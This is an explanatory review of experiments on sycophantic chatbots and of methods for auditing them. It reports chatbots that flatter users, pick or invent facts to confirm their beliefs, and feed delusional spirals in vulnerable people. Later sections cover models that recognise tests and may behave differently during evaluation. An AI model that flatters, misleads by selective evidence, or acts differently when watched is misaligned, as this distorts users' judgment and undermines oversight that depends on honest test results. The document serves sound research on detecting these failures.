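| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.07 (62% higher) | −1.34 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.55 (43% higher) | −1.04 (21% lower) |
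| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

These are large differences for a single exchange, but they could be because the affirming replies made people surer of themselves, the critical ones made them less sure, or both. Cheng's team left out a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

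A later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral comparison. In it, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either an affirming AI or one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. After one conversation, the affirmed group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and was no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng's team measured whether people felt they were in the right, which is different, so both results can be correct. But criticism probably accounts for part of the gap that Cheng's team found.

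### Trusting the flatterer

Participants rated the replies that endorsed them 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the same adviser. They also rated the affirming AI 6–8% higher for competence and 6–9% higher for integrity.

According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated the affirming and critical AIs as objective at the same rate. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When someone asked about having spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, a model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

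Neither the tone of the replies nor their supposed source affected how much they swayed people, although participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it. In the second experiment, the replies had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. But Cheng's team didn't assign that belief, and someone who already found a reply convincing might consider the adviser objective for that reason.

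Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery is making users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic." In the verbal conditioning experiments, people could similarly notice a listener's approval without noticing its effect on them.

### A dispute over the human baseline

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University replied in *Science* that July with a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal effect and described sycophancy as a predictable result of training on users' preferences, but questioned the comparison with people. In a passage quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng wrote that "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" and that top-rated comments from strangers may not resemble what people hear from those they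 know. Meng also warned that a less agreeable assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play, and that users often expect several roles at once. The team had chosen people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because many users treat AI as a neutral outsider. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. It is still unknown whether friends would affirm more or less than strangers.

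Meng's objection affects how we describe the models, since 87% might look less excessive compared with a loyal friend's answers. The experiments compared one kind of reply with another, so the objection doesn't affect them.

### Stronger opinions and higher self-ratings

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people, four topics and four models. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that people who talked with a chatbot instructed to validate them became more extreme and more certain than the comparison groups, one of which used a chatbot without special instructions. They also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

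Chatbots that disagreed with people did not make them less extreme, so in political conversations the effect seems to come from affirmation. People enjoyed the disagreeing chatbots less and were less inclined to use them again. Rathje's team was also struck by people's "blindness to sycophantic AI," as quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

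### Three weeks of affirmation

These experiments involved brief exchanges, but Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study. They assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All the topics involved actions that might be unwise, so that affirmation could do some harm.

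After three weeks, the affirmed group was less satisfied with its real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). It was also more inclined to take personal questions to the AI, which its members now favored nearly as much as close friends and family. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation. If satisfaction is roughly normally distributed, a random member of the affirmed group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The two groups spent equal time with other people.

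A separate experiment suggests why satisfaction might fall. People who had a single conversation with an affirming AI expected that a friend or relative would need more effort to understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

Other expected effects did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, people in the affirmed group were no surer of their views after conversations, no less intellectually humble, and no more likely to think themselves better than average. These findings are hard to reconcile with Rathje's results, but the studies differed in topic and timing. Ibrahim and colleagues measured humility and self-image at the end of the three weeks, and a boost to self-image might fade within days.

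People felt somewhat more understood by the affirming AI as the weeks went on. It kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the change must have been in the users. When 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

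### When every example fits

An assistant can also affirm an idea by supplying evidence for it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "even numbers going up by two," but the rule here was that all three numbers are even. After each of the first two guesses, GPT-5.1 gave participants another example, and they rated their confidence each time.

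| How the assistant chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guessed "going up by two" might next see 8, 10, 12 if the assistant was confirming the guess, or 2, 8, 14 if it was contradicting it. Both examples obey the true rule, so the assistant never had to lie. GPT-5.1 affected people in much the same way without instructions as when the researchers told it to confirm their guesses.

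The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance, but the difference in confidence is far too large for that. Random examples helped most, perhaps because 2, 8, 14 still looks like a steady increase while a random set may not. People who saw random examples also lost most of their confidence, usually rightly, since 70% of them still hadn't found the rule.

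Batista and Griffiths also worked out what would happen to people who reason perfectly but assume that the examples are a fair sample. Suppose 100 people each give rule A a 70% chance and rule B a 30% chance, and each names one of the rules with those probabilities. About 70 name A and see examples generated from A, and about 30 name B and see examples generated from B. Each person becomes surer of the rule they named and feels that they have learned something. But the average belief in A remains 70%, and the group is no closer to the truth, because none of the examples depended on which rule was true.

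### Five encouraging facts about a bakery

How much a fact should count depends on how the assistant selected it. Suppose the woman with the bakery plan thinks the shop has an even chance of surviving. Many independent facts bear on this, such as the rent and the number of people who pass the corner. Each has a 3/5 chance of being encouraging if the shop would survive and a 2/5 chance if it would fail. She tells the assistant that she is hopeful, and over the conversation it gives her five true, encouraging facts.

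If she assumes that the assistant picked each fact at random, then by Bayes' rule she should multiply the odds of survival by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for each one. After five facts, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

Now suppose she knows that the assistant looks at two new facts each time and mentions an encouraging one if there is one. It will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the shop would survive, and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it would fail. Each report should then multiply the odds by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31. If the assistant looks through ten facts each time, it will nearly always find an encouraging one, and she will learn almost nothing from its reports.

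| How the assistant picks each fact | Each report multiplies the odds by | Probability of survival after five reports |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.5 | 88% |
| An encouraging one from two, if possible | 1.31 | 80% |
| An encouraging one from ten, if possible | 1.006 | 51% |

After hearing five encouraging facts, a user who doesn't know about the selection will put the shop's chance of success at 88%, whether each fact was picked at random, as the better of two, or as the best of ten. Selection also makes her far more likely to hear five encouraging facts about a shop that is going to fail. The chance is 1% with random picks, 11% with the better of two, and 97% with the best of ten.

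Bad news is also more informative to a user who knows about the selection. If an assistant searches ten facts for an encouraging one and reports a discouraging one, all ten must have been discouraging. That single report should lower her estimate from 50% to under 2%.

### How a perfect reasoner can spiral

The probabilities in this example come from Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They simulated a user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one and talks with a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the user voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Some of the time it gives whatever answer best supports what she just said, inventing a fact if necessary, and otherwise it reports one of the two facts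 at random. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot affirms both claims equally, so its selectivity between them is zero. But once the user leans toward the false claim, she voices it more often, so she receives more support for it and leans further. Uniform affirmation can therefore entrench whichever side a person favors early on, and so can do harm even with zero selectivity.

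Chandra and colleagues counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and to half of the users when every reply was. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled fewer users than one that invented them to please, so the falsehoods alone don't account for all of the harm.

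The researchers then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the spirals but did not end them, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. These users estimated its sycophancy during the conversation and could detect a very sycophantic chatbot, but moderately sycophantic ones still misled some of them. Sycophancy was harder to detect in chatbots restricted to true facts than in those that could make things up, probably because selected truths look more like ordinary evidence.

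The uninformed "ideal" user calculates perfectly but has a false belief about the chatbot, so it isn't surprising that she can be misled. Ville's inequality, a theorem in probability, limits the informed user's risk. If she starts undecided and has a correct model of how the chatbot might behave, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. That could still be many people. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

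The simulated user can't consult friends, newspapers or a second chatbot, and the researchers picked the probabilities arbitrarily. The model shows that selected evidence can mislead someone even without wishful thinking, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens to real users.

### When the chatbot changes too

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader account called *bidirectional belief amplification*. (A folie à deux is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.) In this account, the user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, which adapts its replies to the conversation so far, adopts it. The user treats this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and voices the suspicion more strongly, and the chatbot adapts again.

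The researchers expect the loop to be most dangerous for people who form confident beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do, and for isolated people who have nobody else to check their ideas with. Two of the researchers had seen similar patterns in patients at UK mental health clinics.

Their experimental evidence is weaker than their account. They ran 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a user with varying levels of paranoia and another playing the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six manners, some of which encouraged paranoia, and no people took part. The simulation supports the claim that a chatbot can adapt to a user's paranoia, but it provides little evidence of how a person would respond.

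### What chat logs can and can't show

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues looked for such loops in 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

In 36% of their messages, the chatbots restated what users had said, and they described the user or the user's ideas as very significant in a similar share. They often did both, rephrasing and extending an idea and telling the user how unusual and important it was. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages.

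The sample can't show that these habits caused the delusions. The researchers recruited people who reported harm, many of them from a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm. The restatements, at least, may be ordinary, since the career reflection agent restated or interpreted what people said far more often. The researchers also used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched those of the majority of human coders 78% of the time.

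*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, whether or not anyone had complained. The researchers looked for signs of *disempowerment*, meaning that the assistant might distort a user's view of reality or weaken the user's judgment. They estimated that about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort reality, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. They found actual disempowerment less often than the potential for it.

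At a rate of one in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have about 76,000 problematic ones a day. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried little risk, so the rate was higher in some other areas. The Decoder also reports that users at first rated some of the problematic conversations favorably.

This sample avoids the selection problem in the 19 logs, but it covers one company's users for one week and can't show what they believed or did a month later. The 19 logs show how a few people's troubles developed, but not how common such cases are.

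### Information, approval or reinforcement?

The verbal conditioning experimenters used signals that carried almost no information, such as "mm-hmm" after a plural noun. An assistant's reply contains reasons and interpretations, so a user who feels more justified afterward may have been persuaded by an argument, pleased by the approval, or rewarded for a certain kind of talk.

Reinforcement can't explain the largest effects that Cheng's team found. In the imagined disputes, participants read a single reply before giving their ratings and had said nothing that it could reinforce. The reply's content probably mattered a good deal, since affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Reinforcement could have contributed in the live chats, but the effect there was smaller, perhaps because people had firmer views about their own conflicts.

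The number puzzle comes closest to isolating the effect of information, because the assistant could raise people's confidence through its choice of examples. Batista and Griffiths also told one version of GPT-5.1 to praise participants enthusiastically but did not tell it which examples to give. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so praise did not lower the rate below the uninstructed version's 5.9%. Approval may have mattered more in the three-week study. The shift toward asking the AI for advice was correlated with feeling understood, not with greater certainty, but this doesn't show that feeling understood caused the shift.

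None of these experiments compared two groups that received the same amount of affirmation, with only one group's affirmation tied to a particular kind of statement. Kennedy's random "mm-hmms" and King's reflection of both positive and negative statements came much closer to that comparison in the 1960s.

The new experiments also provide little evidence about how long the effects last. Cheng's team and Batista and Griffiths took their measurements in the same session, and Rathje's team studied brief conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but the participants were still using the assistant. The career reflection trial, which found no link with praise, did include a follow-up a month later. Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that affirmation did not inflate people's self-image resembles King's result with reflections.

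Insko's questionnaire, given a week after the phone call, is still a better test of lasting effects than the AI experiments. Participants in those experiments came closest to a consequential act when some of them wrote an apology in a dispute they had only imagined.

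## How can conversational influence be measured?

Researchers can check whether an assistant responds selectively by counting its responses to different kinds of user statements in transcripts, but they usually need an experiment to find out whether those responses change what users say or believe.

### Auditing transcripts

An audit has five steps:

1. Define the classes of user statement. A plan might be anything the user hopes or intends to do, and a doubt any reason for not doing it. A message that contains both counts once in each class.
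2. Define the features of a reply that count as rewards. For example, a reply elaborates a statement if it adds a detail, a reason or a next step to it.
3. Give the two sides of the conversation to different coders. One group labels the user's statements without seeing the replies. The other lists the subjects that each reply elaborates, without seeing how the user spoke about them. The researchers then match the two lists.
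4. Have at least two people independently code the same sample for each side, and check how well they agree.
5. Compare how often the assistant elaborates statements of each class.

Researchers should settle the definitions before they look at the data. With five pairs of classes and ten reply features, they could make 50 comparisons, and two or three would probably look significant at the 5% level even if the assistant had no preferences.

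The third step guards against the bias that Truax tested for when he erased clients' words. But a coder who reads only "You could put the oven by the window" can't tell whether the oven was the user's idea or the assistant's. Giving the coder a plain list of the subjects the user has already raised would help.

Agreement is also harder to judge than it looks. Suppose two coders each mark five of 100 replies as challenging the user, but only two of these are the same replies. They agree on 94 of the 100, mostly because challenges are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

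kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only .37 (1 is perfect agreement). Nepal and colleagues had the same problem in their audit of the career agent, where kappa for challenges was .34.

### Eighty plans and thirty doubts

Suppose an audit finds that an assistant elaborated 80 of 100 plans and 30 of 100 doubts.

| | Elaborated | Not elaborated | Odds |
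|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 80 | 20 | 4.00 |
| Doubts | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |

The selectivity, or difference between the two rates, is 50 percentage points. Researchers often also report the *odds ratio*, which is 4.00 divided by 0.43, or about 9.3. The assistant elaborated plans 2.7 times as often, not nine times. The odds ratio is larger because it also counts the statements the assistant passed over.

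To find a 95% interval for the odds ratio, we take its natural logarithm, add and subtract

1.96 × √(1/80 + 1/20 + 1/30 + 1/70)

and convert back. The result runs from about 4.9 to 17.9. If the assistant had elaborated 80 of 100 statements in both classes, the odds ratio would be 1, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.0. The corresponding interval for selectivity would be 11 points either way, so even this result could not rule out a small preference.

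These intervals assume that all 200 statements are independent, but statements from one conversation share a user, a topic and whatever the assistant remembers. An assistant that has started building on a plan will also tend to continue. Suppose the statements came from ten conversations, each with ten plans and ten doubts, and that the assistant's selectivity varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 40 points. The researchers then have ten independent measurements of selectivity, one per conversation. The 95% interval runs from 21 to 79 points, compared with 38 to 62 if the statements are treated as independent.

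One remedy is to resample whole conversations, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. An auditor with 100 conversations would draw 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the selectivity. After doing this 10,000 times, the auditor would use the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Collecting more conversations usually narrows this interval more than collecting longer ones. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* pooled 35 sessions from only four clients, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

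### Does the favored class become more common?

*Sequential analysis* measures how often one kind of statement follows another, which *Time Dependency of Psychotherapeutic Exchanges* calls a transition probability. Researchers can use it to study how therapists respond to clients or how clients respond to therapists. *Development of the therapeutic language coding system (SICOLENTE)* reports what therapists did after a client mentioned an improvement. In solution-focused therapy, the probability that the therapist stayed with the improvement was .47, and the probability that the therapist turned to a problem instead was .03. In cognitive-behavioral therapy, these probabilities were .35 and .16.

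To study the effect on users, we can look at what they say after each kind of reply. Suppose a user voices a plan after 70% of the replies that elaborate a plan and after 40% of neutral replies. This gap suggests that elaborating a plan elicits more plans. To look for learning, as Caracena did, we can look only at what the user says after neutral replies. If plans follow 40% of these replies in the first half of a conversation and 55% in the second, the user may have learned to favor plans.

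The expected counts have to be large enough. If a conversation contains 40 neutral replies and 10% of the user's statements are doubts, we would expect only four doubts after neutral replies. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* excluded transitions with an expected count of five or less.

A rise in unprompted plans could still have other causes. The evidence for the assistant's influence would be stronger if plans rose most in conversations where the assistant was most selective. But a determined user can lead an assistant to reply selectively, so researchers need to change the assistant's messages experimentally.

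### Reversing what the user wants

The simplest change is to reverse the user's position. The woman with the bakery plan could write, "I'm leaning toward the bakery, though I'd miss my salary," or, "I'm leaning toward my salary, though I'd miss the bakery." An auditor sends each message in a separate conversation.

| Reply when she leans toward the bakery | Reply when she leans toward her job | Likely explanation |
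|---|---|---|
| Supports the bakery | Supports the job | The assistant sides with the user |
| Supports the bakery | Supports the bakery | The assistant favors the bakery |
| Supports the job | Supports the job | The assistant favors the job |
| Supports the job | Supports the bakery | The assistant argues the other side |

A test that used only the first message could not distinguish the first two rows. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave a small Llama model both sides of 25 topics. When the user said books are better than movies, the model agreed 90% of the time, which looks like flattery, but it disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it usually agreed with whichever side the user took.

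Two-sided tests also show whether a remedy works. Buchan altered the model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic. The model agreed with users' opinions much less often, but it became 20% less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round.

The two messages should differ only in the user's position, but this is hard to arrange. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found an unintended second difference in SycEval, a test of whether models give in when users object. SycEval's designers had compared objections made before the model answered with those made afterward, and attributed the difference in results to timing. But in the milder versions, only the early objections named an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added late objections that also named one. Naming an answer made models adopt the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage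 points more often. With naming held constant, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

The bakery messages could easily have a similar flaw. "I found a shop with an oven" is specific and cheerful, while "I'm not sure about money" is vague, so an assistant might elaborate on the first only because it contains more detail. *SyPS* (2026) describes a test that presents each situation in eight versions, including one with a confident user and one with a hesitant user. Comparing an assistant's responses to such versions could show whether it favors plans or just confidence.

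Gupta and colleagues also collected 20 replies to each prompt. A model that gives in 20% of the time would seem never to give in if researchers looked only at its most likely reply.

### Changing one reply

Researchers can use matched prompts to test how an assistant responds to a user. To test how its replies affect the rest of the conversation, they can copy a conversation up to some point, change one message in one copy, and compare how the two copies continue.

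*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how one chatbot reply affects later ones, using conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with vulnerabilities such as mania or depression. In each conversation that became concerning, the researchers found the first reply that an AI judge had scored at 7 or more out of 10 for concerning behavior. They made two copies of the conversation, replaced that reply with a safer one in one copy, and let both continue. The chatbot's behavior remained less concerning in the changed copy for the next five turns, with no significant sign that the difference was fading.

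This is good evidence that one reply can redirect a conversation, at least between two models. However, the judge scored the later messages with the earlier ones in view, so the safer reply may have made the later ones look better. Weilnhammer and colleagues measured the chatbot's later behavior, but a test for selective reinforcement would have to measure the user's.

Li and colleagues used recorded user messages instead. They replaced a single reply with the word "Acknowledged," replayed the user's remaining messages and let the model answer them again. Of 237 conversations in which a model had done poorly, 64% had at least one reply whose removal improved the result. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so some improvements may have been luck. Replay shows how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, but it can't detect reinforcement, because the user's messages stay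 the same whatever the assistant does.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports the reverse procedure. The researchers rewrote one of the person's messages in a real conversation, kept the rest fixed, and looked at the assistant's next reply. The reply shifted in the direction they had predicted. They chose this method because fully simulated participants had behaved differently from people.

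Real people can't have the same conversation twice. For them, the equivalent is to assign different people at random to different replies.

### Trials with a phase in which the reward stops

A randomized trial of selective reinforcement needs two assistants that affirm equally often but differ in what they affirm. One might affirm 80% of plans and 30% of doubts, and the other 55% of each. Each would then affirm 110 statements from a user who voiced 100 plans and 100 doubts. But if selective affirmation works, the first assistant's user may voice 150 plans and 50 doubts, and so receive 135 affirmations. To keep the totals equal, researchers can pair participants across the two groups and give the second assistant's user as many affirmations as the first's, regardless of whether that user is voicing plans or doubts.

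The trial should begin with a baseline in which everyone gets even-handed replies. After the selective phase, everyone returns to even-handed replies. This stops the extra affirmation for plans but keeps the conversation going, whereas conversation broke down when Azrin's experimenters stopped reacting. A week or more later, someone who appears unconnected with the assistant asks about the decision. The pattern of results would distinguish the three kinds of influence.

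| Kind of influence | Difference while replies are selective | Difference after they become even-handed | Difference a week later, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Yes | Disappears at once | No |
| Learning within the conversation | Yes | Persists, then may fade | No |
| Transfer | Yes | Usually persists | Yes |

Psychologists have used parts of this design for decades. In 1974 Auerswald gave 40 women an eight-minute baseline, ten minutes of either restatements or interpretations, and eight more minutes without them. *Psychotherapy Process in the Exploration Stage* (Goates-Jones, 2004) reports that interpretations increased the women's statements about their own feelings and restatements reduced them. Goates-Jones objects that the early minutes of a session differ from later ones anyway, but this is a less serious problem than it would be with only one group, because both of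 Auerswald's groups followed the same timetable.

In another 1974 experiment, Barnabei had counselors use only reflections of feeling, only open questions or only confrontations for ten minutes at a time, whatever the client said. The type of reply made no significant difference to the clients' language. Goates-Jones takes this as evidence that indiscriminate replies do not reinforce anything. The theory predicts this result, but with only 20 participants the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

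### What if the plans deserved more support?

An assistant may elaborate on plans more often than on other statements because the plans are better. To check for this, independent raters who have not seen the replies could divide the statements into strong and weak ones.

| | Strong statements elaborated | Weak statements elaborated | All elaborated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76 of 100 |
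| Doubts | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 34 of 100 |

The overall selectivity is 42 points, but it is zero among strong statements and zero among weak ones, because this assistant favors strong statements and there were more strong plans than strong doubts. Its replies might still teach the user to voice more plans, much as Rogers's clearer answers to clear statements could have taught clients to be clear. Comparing statements of equal merit shows whether a preference is justified, but not whether it influences the user.

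Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a classifier that checked, among other things, whether Claude's praise was in proportion to the merit of an idea. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates don't show which side of a question Claude favored.

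Measures that ignore merit can also misclassify kindness as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) checked the scorers that Cheng and colleagues had used for free replies. One flags any reply that acknowledges the user's feelings, even if its conclusion is sound. Cold replies written to avoid all the flagged features passed, although most failed FIGS's own standard for appropriate validation. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that sycophancy overlaps with empathy, and that people liked some parts of sycophancy, such as excitement, but not obsequiousness.

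The psychotherapy researchers William Stiles and David Shapiro raised a deeper objection to the many studies that had correlated how much of a technique clients received with how well they did. In a 1994 passage that Goates-Jones quotes, they wrote that this logic rests on the "absurd assumption" that therapists deliver techniques regardless of what clients need. Good therapists adapt, which *Exploring therapeutic responsiveness* describes as trying to do the right thing at the right time.

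Suppose reassurance helps everyone a little, and an assistant gives the most to its most frightened users. Those users may still end up more frightened than the rest, so reassurance will seem to have hurt them. If they improve enough to match the rest, it will seem to have done nothing.

Goates-Jones describes evidence that how helpful a reply is depends on what the client needs. In 1988 Clara Hill and colleagues found that paraphrase, interpretation and confrontation were the most helpful replies when clients were barely engaged with their feelings. When clients were more engaged, all kinds of reply were about equally helpful. Averaging over both situations would hide this difference.

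Researchers can reduce the problem by recording the user's state just before each reply and comparing only replies to users in similar states. This fails if the assistant responds to something the researchers didn't record. Assigning replies at random is more reliable because the reply no longer depends on what the user needs, but it stops the assistant from adapting as it normally would. It is better to compare the assistant's usual way of adapting with another sensible one.

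### When the judge is a model

Auditors usually use language models to code many thousands of replies, but these judges may miss the very behavior that auditors are trying to detect. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, used two AI judges. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases in which the judges disagreed and found sycophancy in 520. They also reviewed 100 cases in which the judges agreed and changed ten from acceptable to sycophantic. The judges were therefore too lenient in many cases, at least by the researchers' standards.

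Comparing an AI judge's scores with people's is a useful check, but a weak one if people disagree with one another. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the AI judge's scores correlated at .49 with those of individual clinicians, while the clinicians' scores correlated with one another at only .41. The judge was about as reliable as another clinician, so its score for a single reply is not very reliable.

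Random mistakes by the judge usually make selectivity look smaller, but mistakes that depend on the class of statement can make an assistant look selective when it isn't. Suppose an assistant elaborates 55% of both plans and doubts. The judge detects 95% of the elaborations of plans but also mislabels 20% of the other replies to plans as elaborations. For doubts, these rates are 80% and 5%. The judge will then report that the assistant elaborated 61% of plans and 46% of doubts, an apparent selectivity of 15 points.

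If people hand-code a sample from each class, they can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This brings both figures back to 55%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that also uses these error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between parts of the data.

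### When the user is a model

Simulated users are a bigger problem for a study of reinforcement, because the study has to measure how users react. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap. Most of the simulators also behaved much like one another, so repeating a test with several of them may add little independent evidence. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) lists four ways simulated users can differ from people: style, how much they reveal at once, when they ask for clarification and how they react to errors.

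In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a better simulator against a program that learned to tell it from real users. About 72% of its conversations passed as natural, compared with 10% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol playing a user. The simulator both passed and carried out the assigned task in 46% of its conversations. However, a conversation had to fool only one of three detectors to pass, and a simulator that writes like a person may still respond differently to approval.

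The chatbots in Ko and Geiping's debates drifted toward each other's style. A simulated user who grows more enthusiastic about a plan may therefore reflect only one model adapting to another. Researchers could check a simulator against an experiment with a known human result. For example, King's students made more positive statements about themselves when an interviewer reflected those statements, so a simulator that does not do the same is a poor stand-in for them. Until a simulator passes such checks, it is safer to use simulated users to study assistants' behavior and real people to study effects on users.

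### Tests that models recognize

An assistant may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. Four open models scored between .78 and .81, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so given one transcript of each kind, they would rank the test as more test-like about 80% of the time. A model that recognizes a test may not act differently during it, but its good results are harder to trust. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so the lack of any comment is weak reassurance.

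*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several ways to make evaluations more realistic, such as giving the auditor real system prompts or replaying real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of treating the conversation as a test about as often as models do in ordinary use.

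Klem and Peters found differences on consumer sites, so auditors who send messages through an API could get the wrong answer even if the messages are perfectly realistic.

### What current audits miss

OpenAI's method helps estimate how common a behavior will be. The researchers applied it to 20 kinds of disallowed or misaligned behavior across several GPT-5 models. When the real rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Some of its errors were large, including one prediction that was 21 times too low. The method could estimate selectivity if auditors labeled the user's last message as well as the new reply. But it generates only one reply, so it can't show how the user would respond.

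Anthropic has used Petri, its open-source audit tool, to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model creates the scenario and plays the user, and another scores the transcript for behavior such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make it harder for the tested model to recognize a test. Petri can follow a conversation over many turns, but the user is simulated. A sycophancy score for a whole transcript also can't show whether the assistant affirmed everything the user said or only the user's plans.

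Fixed sets of test conversations go out of date. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found that models released within about a year of one test scored nearly perfectly on it. A program that learned from each model's replies could still find failures. Such a search shows that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

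The largest of these studies with real people is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either to talk with Gemini 3 Pro or to read cards that argued for one side. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after, and could then act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

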